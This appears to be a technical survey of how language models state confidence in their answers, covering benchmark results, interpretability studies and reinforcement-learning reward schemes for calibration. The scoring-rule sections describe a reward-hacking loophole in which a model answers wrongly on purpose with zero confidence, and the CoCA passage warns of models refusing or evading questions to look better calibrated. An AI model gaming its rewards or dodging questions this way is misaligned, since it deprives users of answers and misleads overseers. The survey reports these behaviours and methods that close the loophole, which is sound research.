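When the model lists several candidates, the user takes the one with the highest number as the answer. A full distribution also includes "none of the above" for the chance that every named candidate is wrong. If the numbers in the distribution don't add up to one, the user can divide each by their sum. Since every option has a probability, the user can also apply temperature scaling. Including "none of the above" may make the probabilities less well calibrated, as Kadavath and colleagues found with multiple-choice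 questions.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of converting phrases into numbers. One used a survey in which 123 people gave the probability that each phrase suggested to them. The other used a model's accuracy on labelled questions, so if 60% of the answers it called "likely" were right, "likely" became 0.6.

### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

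Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) believed that *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* was the first work to get calibrated confidence from a language model in ordinary language. They expected a model would need training for this, because people's expressions of doubt reflect what is hard for people, and different things were hard for GPT-3.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" (Lin et al., 2022) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's answer and a target confidence, which was GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type of subtraction problem right, the target was 30% for every problem of that type, including those it had answered correctly. The model therefore learned to recognise the types of question it tended to get wrong, which is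 not quite the same as judging a particular answer.

The researchers then tested the model on two unfamiliar sets of problems, one with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and one with harder multiplication and division. The ECE uses bins with equal numbers of answers. The constant is the single value that worked best on the training problems.

| Score | Several answers: Brier | Several answers: ECE | Multiply and divide: Brier | Multiply and divide: ECE |
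|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated number was clearly the best score on the first set. GPT-3's median accuracy there was 65%, compared with 21% on the training problems, and its stated confidence also rose, but by too little. On multiplication and division, the stated number had the worst ECE of the four and did no better than the constant on the Brier score. Lin, Hilton and Evans describe the calibration as generalising reasonably well to both sets, which seems to overstate the result on the second.

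With 50 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as it was after fine-tuning, at least when the researchers averaged over the numbers it might have written instead of taking the most likely one.

### Asking without training

Tian and colleagues asked models for their confidence without training them to state it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. For comparison, they estimated each model's conditional probability of an answer by sampling ten answers, merging those with the same meaning and taking the share of the most common one. The table averages the ECE over the five models.

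| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.106 | 0.228 | 0.428 |
| One number with the answer | 0.057 | 0.220 | 0.382 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.046 | 0.153 | 0.365 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.256 |
| Phrases, survey values | 0.086 | 0.175 | 0.349 |
| Phrases, values from labelled questions | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.098 |

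Tian and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is typically better calibrated than the sampled probabilities, often with half the ECE. But on SciQ and TruthfulQA, asking the model for a single number was only slightly better. The large improvements came from asking for four guesses or from fitting the model's confidence phrases to labelled data. Fitting replaces each phrase with its measured accuracy, which is a form of recalibration, so a low ECE is expected.

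Neither stated confidence nor sampling was clearly better at ranking answers. Tian and colleagues measured the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. On TriviaQA, a single stated number scored slightly higher than sampling for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 and slightly lower for GPT-4. It scored well below sampling for Claude 1 (0.839 against 0.915) and Llama 2 (0.793 against 0.865). This measure also depends on accuracy, and the two methods don't always choose the same answer, so the gaps may not come from ranking alone.

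### Why alternatives reduce overconfidence

If candidate answers exclude one another, at most one can be right, so their probabilities can't add up to more than one:

$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k \leq 1$$

Suppose Olympia and Corinth are competing answers to the same question. A model asked only about Olympia might state 0.9, and in a separate conversation it might state 0.5 for Corinth. These probabilities are inconsistent because they add up to more than 1, but neither conversation contains both. If the model rates both cities in one reply, 0.5 for Corinth leaves at most 0.5 for Olympia. The model can still exceed this limit, but it now generates each number with the competing answers in its context. Tian and colleagues compare this to psychology experiments in which people became less overconfident after considering the opposite of what they believed.

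The argument fails when two different guesses can both be correct, as with the English Civil War question, where either faction would be right. It also fails when two guesses are different wordings of the same answer.

Most of the improvement that Tian and colleagues found seems to come from lower stated confidence rather than better ranking of answers by confidence. For GPT-4 on SciQ, asking for four guesses instead of one cut the ECE from 0.201 to 0.056, but the area under the accuracy-coverage curve fell from 0.843 to 0.815. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4's confidence was already well calibrated with one guess, the ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.041. A method that only lowers confidence would likewise improve the calibration of an overconfident model and slightly worsen that of a calibrated one.

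### Strong overconfidence on reasoning tasks

Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion at about the same time. They asked GPT-3, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an answer and a single confidence score on eight question sets covering arithmetic, common sense, symbol manipulation, law and ethics. The average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. The average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's confidence only weakly indicated which answers were right.

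The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Tian and colleagues tested whether stated confidence was better than sampled probabilities. On TruthfulQA, a single stated number was better but still badly overconfident, with an average ECE of 0.382. Xiong and colleagues mostly judged stated confidence by how close it came to ideal calibration and ranking.

Calibration also depends on the task, because stated confidence changes less than accuracy does. A model that states 0.9 every time has an ECE of zero if it is right 90% of the time and 0.55 if it is right 35% of the time. Large models answer many trivia questions correctly, so high confidence causes little calibration error there. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.66 when it answered immediately. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the ECE fell to 0.10 because it was right more often. Its confidence did not become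 more informative, as the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55.

In one extreme example, GPT-4 with written reasoning solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its AUROC must have been exactly 0.5 because its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

The comparison with sampling also depends on the task. On GSM8K, agreement among five reasoned answers from GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for the model's stated confidence. Tian and colleagues had sampled short factual answers, where a model can repeat the same misconception ten times.

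Xiong and colleagues also tried to improve stated confidence with better prompts. In one method, the model gave a confidence for each step of its solution, and these were multiplied together. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, so this score penalises long solutions much as the sequence probability does. No prompt was always best. Self-probing improved on the plain prompt most consistently for GPT-4, while asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5. On five question sets, GPT-3.5's average AUROC was 0.65 with several guesses and 0.56 with reasoning followed by a single confidence score, so asking for several guesses can sometimes improve the ranking too.

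### Current models on ConfidenceBench

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. There were 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation and specific words from well-known books. The other 50 were "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100.

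The table shows some of the results. The last column is the Brier score, $a(1-a)$, that a model with overall accuracy $a$ would get by giving every answer a confidence of $a$.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier of that constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
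| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.758 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.749 | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| One human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

The best models are much better calibrated here than those of 2023, and their confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones. But this isn't true of every recent model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than the constant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only matched it.

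ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, 0.1875, which is the expected Brier score for guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25%. They report that five models did worse than this. But the baseline is low because a guesser who admits to guessing is well calibrated, not because the guesses are useful. Claude Opus 4.1 falls short of 0.1875, yet its confidence was clearly more informative than a constant at its own accuracy. By that comparison, the human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, improved on the constant more than any model did.

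The mix of questions also makes the ranking easier, because a model can raise its AUROC considerably just by giving unknowable questions low confidence, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its correct calculations from its wrong ones.

### Confidence after long reasoning

The three GPT-5 entries are the same model with different amounts of reasoning before the answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that more reasoning broadly improves calibration, but the evidence is thin. Standard effort had a lower Brier score than low effort (0.117 against 0.141), but high effort brought no further gain. The standard deviations over three runs were between 0.006 and 0.016. ECE and accuracy hardly changed.

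Long reasoning doesn't always remove overconfidence. The forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied reasoned before every prediction and was still overconfident.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The results look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions from Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety. Models state a confidence with each answer, and the benchmark reports a root-mean-square calibration error:

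$$\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)^2}$$

Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight, so the root-mean-square error is never lower than the ECE for the same bins. With gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 in two equally full bins, the ECE is 0.30 and the root-mean-square error is 0.36.

According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the first models tested had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. By August 2025, calibration errors on its leaderboard ranged from 34% to 89%. The table below shows four of Scale AI's figures as of 18 February 2026, taken from a wiki article, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives the confidence a model would have to state for every question to produce the same calibration error.

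| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |

Gemini's error could be lower than the first models' entirely because it is more accurate, since its equivalent confidence is still close to certainty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro seem to have also become somewhat more cautious. Later models with higher accuracy will probably have lower errors even if they are no more cautious.

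The same two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an ECE below 0.09 on ConfidenceBench. Part of the difference comes from how the exam was built. Contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had failed or, for multiple-choice questions, had answered no better than chance. This rule excluded many questions on which high confidence would have been justified, so models look more overconfident on the exam than they are on ordinary questions. The effect should be weaker for models released after the questions were chosen, such as these two.

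Errors in the reference answers also inflate the figures. According to the wiki article, a FutureHouse investigation suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is counted as confidently wrong. But these errors affect only some of the questions, and they can't alone explain a calibration error near 50%.

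### Scores bunched on round numbers

The models that Xiong and colleagues tested mostly stated confidence values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The researchers suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. Training can also affect which values a model states. The GPT-3 model that Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned seemed to produce only percentages that had appeared in its training data.

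Bunched scores are hard to use even when they are calibrated. If a model states 95% confidence for 70% of its answers, a system designed to answer only the safest half of its questions can't use the scores to pick that half. Recalibration can't separate the tied answers. Averaging several stated confidences for each answer can break some of the ties, but it requires more calls to the model.

Newer models vary in how much of the confidence scale they use. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of values, and its accuracy rose steadily with its stated confidence. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. The cluster at 25% may come partly from the prompt, which defined 25 as a random guess among the four options.

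### Sensitivity to wording and scale

Small changes to the prompt can substantially change calibration. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to state its confidence after its answer instead of with it, the ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA and from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ. When they asked for two guesses instead of one, the same change made almost no difference on TriviaQA. A confidence threshold chosen for one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and questions.

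The user must also choose how to convert a rating to a value between 0 and 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, a reply of 4 becomes 0.8 if the user divides by five, or 0.75 if the user maps 1 to zero and 5 to one. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) describes trying verbal categories, several numerical ranges and worked examples to find a prompt that would suit different models.

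Phrases aren't necessarily safer than numbers. GPT-4's expected calibration error on SciQ was 0.148 when the phrases were given probabilities from a survey of people and 0.028 when the probabilities came from labelled questions, so its use of the phrases didn't match the way people understood them. Lin, Hilton and Evans found that meaningless labels worked slightly better in training than words such as "lowest".

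Asking for confidence afterwards can also make the model change its answer. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested four models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and followed the answers with challenges such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some models changed correct answers, while others kept them and had confidence that better matched their correctness. A neutral request for a number is less likely to suggest that the answer is wrong.

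### Replies without a usable score

Some replies contain no number or no clear answer. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable reply 18.7% of the time. Most unusable replies came from the questions about specific words in books, often because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

Leaving out unusable replies would favour models that refuse the hardest questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead assign each one a random answer and a confidence of 25%, for an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Under this rule, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could have improved its Brier score from 0.367 to about 0.19 by refusing every question. Reporting the share of unusable replies separately avoids having to choose a penalty.

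A second model can extract answers and confidence scores from loosely formatted replies. Scale AI uses o3-mini to do this for Humanity's Last Exam and to decide whether each answer is correct. Scale AI notes that a different judge model or prompt could give slightly different results in borderline cases.

### Questions that cannot be answered

A good confidence score should be low when the model has no way of knowing the answer. On the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, most models stated low confidence, typically 25%, but they were underconfident because they guessed right far more often than that. Perhaps general knowledge made some options more plausible than others, although the human volunteer got only 28% of these questions right.

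These questions are easy to recognise as unknowable, and the prompt gave a number to use for guesses. High confidence is a bigger risk when a question looks answerable, as on TruthfulQA, where the ready answer is a popular misconception. GPT-4 used much less confident phrases there than on TriviaQA or SciQ, but its single-number ECE was 0.350, compared with 0.024 on TriviaQA.

Reasoning may make this problem worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 test built from many kinds of unanswerable question, showing that training models to reason can make them less willing to abstain and lead them to give confident false answers. A model's low confidence about a kiosk in Madrid is therefore weak evidence that it will also express doubt about a question with a false premise or a missing detail.

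## How stated confidence is produced and trained

Xiong and colleagues suspected that models state high, round numbers because people do. If a model only imitates how people talk, its stated confidence has no particular connection to the answer it has just given. Alternatively, the number may draw on an internal signal about that answer. Stated confidence does predict correctness to some extent, which suggests such a signal, but imitation could produce the same result if the model has learned that people sound surer about capital cities than about medieval battles. The output alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have looked at what happens inside the model when it writes the number.

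### Computed on request or stored in advance

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests two hypotheses about when a model computes the confidence it states. Under just-in-time computation, the model works out its confidence from the question and answer only when asked for a rating. Under cached retrieval, the model computes a confidence signal as it finishes the answer, stores the signal in the hidden states at that point in the text, and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

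The main tests used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt contained a TriviaQA question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break and instructions to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and the model wrote its chosen phrase next.

The design relies on each token position being able to read only from earlier positions. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so nothing the model computes there can be a response to that request, although the prompt's opening line mentions an earlier answer by the model, which might hint that a review is coming. A confidence signal at the line break would therefore support cached retrieval, while a signal that first appears at the colon would support just-in-time computation.

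### Four interventions

The researchers began with steering. They averaged the hidden states for 25 answers with the highest ratings and 25 with the lowest, all of them correct, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering also worked at the colon, but at later layers, 30 to 35. It had no effect at the control position, the token just after the line break.

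In the next test, patching, the researchers removed the answer by replacing its input vectors with averages from other questions, and the rating dropped to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state in one layer, at the line break only. This recovered 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25, while restoring it at the control token instead recovered none.

To test whether the line break stores a confidence level separate from the content of the answer, the researchers copied its hidden state from one question to another. A state from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and a state from a high-rated answer raised the rating of a low-rated one. These shifts were larger than the disruption from swaps between answers with similar ratings, so the copied state carried a confidence level and not just the content of the answer.

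Finally, the researchers traced the signal's route by blocking attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier positions to later ones. They used a shorter prompt that had the model give a digit from 0 to 9.

| Position that reads | Position it can no longer read | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | Question and answer | about 10% |
| Colon | Control token after the line break | about 10% |
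| Colon | Line break | about 21% |
| Line break | Answer | about 20% |

Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, which is strong evidence against just-in-time computation. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer had its largest effect at layers 22 to 28, and blocking attention from the colon to the line break had its largest effect at layers 30 to 36. This order is expected if the signal passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

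It is less clear how much the rating depends on this route. With the original prompt, stopping the colon from reading the line break had no effect, possibly because the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between also pass the signal along. When the researchers stopped every later position from reading the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break read it, 40% changed, so the line break relays a good part of the information, but other positions must relay the rest.

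The findings mostly held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But overwriting the hidden state at the line break with an average, which had disrupted Gemma's rating, had no effect on Magistral's. Magistral's reasoning trace also carried information about confidence, mostly near the end, so the model probably had other places to retrieve it from.

### What the stored signal contains

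Stated confidence depends on more than the answer's token probabilities, so the stored signal is not just a summary of them. Kumaran and colleagues predicted Gemma's stated confidence from six summaries of those probabilities, such as the mean and the minimum log probability. The six together explained 10% of the variance, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering the position just before the answer, which produces the probabilities for the first answer token, left the rating unchanged.

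Mean token log probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. This is compatible with the 38% of variance explained, which measures how well the hidden state predicts the confidence the model will state, not whether the answer is right. Some of that variance could come from the topic of the question or from a general tendency towards high ratings.

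The percentages need careful interpretation. The regression used thousands of activations in one case and six numbers in the other. When the researchers tuned the regression differently in another analysis, the hidden state at the line break explained about 75% of the variance. The model's ratings of the same answers under two versions of the prompt shared only 40% of their variance, so even a good predictor of one set would explain much less than 100% of the other.

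The experiments also do not rule out imitation. A model could have learned from human writing which kinds of answer people sound sure about, and could compute and store that judgement as it processes the answer. The experiments do make it unlikely that the model makes up a rating only when asked for one. The researchers did not test whether an instruction to sound confident changes the stored signal or only the final step of putting it into words.

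### A circuit that inflates confidence

A signal can carry real information about the answer and still come out too high. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence up. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated the answer from 0 to 99. The search had four steps:

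1. Take a wrong answer and replace it in the conversation with the true one.
2. Measure the model's preference for high ratings, defined as the average logit of six high numbers minus the average logit of six low ones, before and after the replacement.
3. Keep the cases in which the model was confidently wrong and the replacement sharply reduced this preference.
4. Estimate how much each attention head and each feed-forward block contributes to the preference in those cases.

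A few components in the middle and late layers produced most of the preference for high ratings, and they were largely the same for all three question sets. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, removed 74% to 79% of that preference.

The circuit seems to raise confidence in whatever answer the model itself chose, whether or not it is true. In a control experiment, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers replaced this with either "politician" (the true answer), "priest" (plausible but wrong) or "board game" (unrelated). Across many such questions, the preference for high ratings fell by 8.5 for true answers, 7.7 for plausible wrong ones and 8.7 for unrelated ones.

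This applies only to the cases the researchers selected. In another group of cases, inserting the true answer raised the model's confidence, and none of the ten most important components there were among the ten in the overconfidence circuit. So stated confidence can respond to whether an answer is true, but through different components. This is compatible with the stored signal in Gemma. The rating may combine an informative signal with an upward bias that doesn't depend on correctness, though nobody has yet shown both in one model.

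Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove the push by subtracting an "overconfidence direction" from the activations of the ten most important components during the rating step. The table compares the ECE at the best subtraction strength with the ECE after ordinary logistic recalibration, which used labels for half the answers. PopQA contains questions about entities of varying popularity, and NQOpen contains questions that people typed into Google.

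| Model and question set | No change | Best steering | Logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Recalibration worked better than steering in all four cases and needs no access to the model's activations. The researchers present steering as further evidence that the circuit causes overconfidence, not as a better method, and the reductions are persuasive as evidence.

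They report no AUROC, so the effect on ranking is uncertain. But for Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 and raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, while the answers stayed the same. Since the Brier score got worse even though calibration improved, the confidence scores almost certainly became less able to separate right answers from wrong ones.

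### Proper scoring rules as rewards

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Supervised fine-tuning, as in the GPT-3 experiment of Lin, Hilton and Evans, needs a target confidence for every example, but nobody can observe the true chance that a particular answer is right. Reinforcement learning requires only a check of whether each answer is right. The model writes an answer and a confidence, a program grades the answer, and training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely.

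This works only if the best number to state is the true chance of being right. A rule with that property is called a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is one. If the chance of a correct answer is $p$ and the model states $c$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $c$, and the second is zero only when $c = p$. For $p = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5, and 0.30 for stating 1.

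Some reasonable-looking scoring rules don't reward a model for stating its true chance of being correct. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being correct were $p = 0.7$, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1. Training would therefore teach the model to claim certainty whenever its chance of being correct was above one half.

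The Brier score also measures discrimination, so this reward favours a model that distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. But it can only train the model to use information it has or can learn.

There is a loophole if training changes the answers as well as the confidence. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0 gets a perfect Brier score. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a method from Damani and colleagues, closes the loophole by also rewarding correctness:

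$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so this maximum increases with the chance of being right.

The logarithmic rule is also proper. It gives $\log c$ for a correct answer and $\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one, which penalizes confident errors much more severely. With this rule, a model can still score better by answering wrongly on purpose, even if a correct answer earns an extra 1. A model with an even chance of being right would expect $0.5 + \log 0.5 = -0.19$ at best, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get 0.

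### Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule and avoids the loophole by rewarding only the confidence. The model writes an answer, which training treats as fixed, and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers keep confidence values slightly above 0 and below 1, because a wrong answer given with full confidence would otherwise receive an infinite penalty.

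They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, then tested it on TriviaQA and two unfamiliar multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MedQA (medical exams). The table includes a probe trained on the same task.

| Question set | Untrained: ECE | Untrained: AUROC | Trained: ECE | Trained: AUROC | Probe: ECE | Probe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.346 | 0.586 | 0.023 | 0.859 | 0.019 | 0.817 |
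| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 0.639 | 0.482 | 0.537 |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.508 | 0.115 | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.551 |

On TriviaQA, the trained model's stated confidence ranked answers better than the probe, agreement among sampled answers (0.821) or sequence probability (0.780). Bani-Harouni and colleagues see this as a sign that the model already had information about its answers that its ratings did not reflect. That is plausible, but training could also have taught it which kinds of trivia question it tends to get wrong. The much lower AUROC on the unfamiliar sets suggests that some of the gain was specific to trivia, although the untrained model's ratings were also close to useless there.

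Training improved the ranking more reliably than the calibration. For Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.598 to 0.907, but the ECE was still 0.148. Recalibration could remove most of this calibration error without changing the ranking.

The size of the improvement also depends on how the untrained model is prompted. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.362 on TriviaQA when it rated its answers from 0 to 10, but an ECE of 0.06 there when it used the ten phrases of Kumaran and colleagues. The two groups graded answers differently, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but a better prompt might have achieved part of the calibration gain from training. It would probably not have matched the trained model's ranking of answers, since the phrases had an AUROC of only 0.65.

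### Confidence before the answer

If a model states its confidence first, a system can send a hard question to a stronger model before paying for a long answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, train models to do this with a method called CoCA. For each training question, the model writes several complete replies, each with a confidence followed by an answer. The share of correct answers in the group, $\hat{p}$, becomes the target, and the reward for the confidence is

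$$-(c - \hat{p})^2$$

With $G$ independent replies, the expected penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)/G$, so the best number to state is still $p$, but the target is much less noisy than a single outcome. For $p = 0.5$, the second term falls from 0.25 with one reply to 0.03 with eight.

CoCA addresses the loophole by giving the tokens that state the confidence only the calibration reward and the answer tokens only a correctness reward, so the model gains nothing by answering wrong on purpose. The researchers warn that training for accuracy first and confidence afterwards can lead a model to refuse or evade questions to make its confidence look better.

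After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics alone, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. Producing a confidence estimate took about ten tokens, at least 92% fewer than with methods that answer first.

Like P(IK), a confidence score that the model writes before its answer estimates only the chance of answering the question correctly, so it can't reflect a sign error made halfway through the answer.

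### Confidence priors in reasoning models

A scoring rule can reward only the numbers a model states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from three open reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. They call this starting distribution of stated confidence the confidence prior, and argue that it limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

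Their argument treats each possible number as an option with its own logit, $\eta_i$. If the model states number $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and an expected reward of $u_i$, and $J$ is its average reward over all numbers, then the training signal for that option is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, but states 0.95 in 99% of its replies and 0.3 in the other 1%. Under the Brier rule, the training signal in favour of 0.3 is only 0.004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the signal would be 0.106, about 25 times stronger. So a better number gains probability very slowly if the model rarely states it.

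The Qwen3-8B model described earlier, which used only a few confidence values, was trained with RLCR. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

To widen the range, Wang and colleagues add a round of supervised fine-tuning, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning:

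1. Sample 50 replies to each training question and compute the share $q$ that are correct.
2. Replace the confidence in each reply with the target $\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}y$.
3. Select replies so that every target value is equally common.
4. Train the model on the confidence in all selected replies, but on the reasoning and answer only in correct ones.

If 40% of the replies to a question are correct, a correct reply gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The average target is $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, which matches the model's success rate, and correct replies still get higher targets than wrong ones. The balancing in step 3 disturbs this match somewhat, but without it 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The last step lets the model learn to state low confidence from its wrong replies without learning to repeat them.

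The researchers tested this with five reinforcement learning methods, including their own runs of the three described above. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems (familiar) and eight sets of general questions (unfamiliar).

| Training | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: AUROC | Familiar: ECE | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: AUROC | Unfamiliar: ECE |
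|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.593 | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.454 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.642 | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.585 | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.464 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.653 | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.440 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.672 | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.457 | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.656 | 0.811 | 0.169 | 0.437 | 0.699 | 0.240 |
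| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 0.676 | 0.870 | 0.143 | 0.456 | 0.739 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.636 | 0.807 | 0.200 | 0.437 | 0.668 | 0.241 |
| CalibSFT, then CoCA | 0.651 | 0.856 | 0.185 | 0.456 | 0.712 | 0.189 |

CalibSFT improved the AUROC and ECE of all five methods on both kinds of question. A calibration reward doesn't guarantee a better ranking. C3RL, one of the two methods not in the table, had AUROCs of 0.684 and 0.622 on its own, both below those of the untrained model.

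### Transfer to unfamiliar questions

Lower confidence carries over to unfamiliar questions much better than the ability to rank answers does. On these questions, CoCA roughly halved the ECE, from 0.469 to 0.241, but raised the AUROC only from 0.657 to 0.668. The untrained model was so overconfident that lowering its confidence would have reduced the ECE by itself. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning also reduced the ECE, but it worsened the ranking.

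The Brier score gives a stricter test. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on unfamiliar questions was about 0.44, and stating that confidence for every one of them would give a Brier score of about 0.25. Rewarding Doubt matched this, while CoCA scored 0.27 and RLCR 0.31. When CalibSFT came first, all three scored between 0.22 and 0.23, slightly better than the constant. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a user wouldn't know the right constant for new questions, but it shows how little of the benefit remained on unfamiliar questions. On familiar questions, RLCR scored 0.14, compared with 0.23 for a constant.

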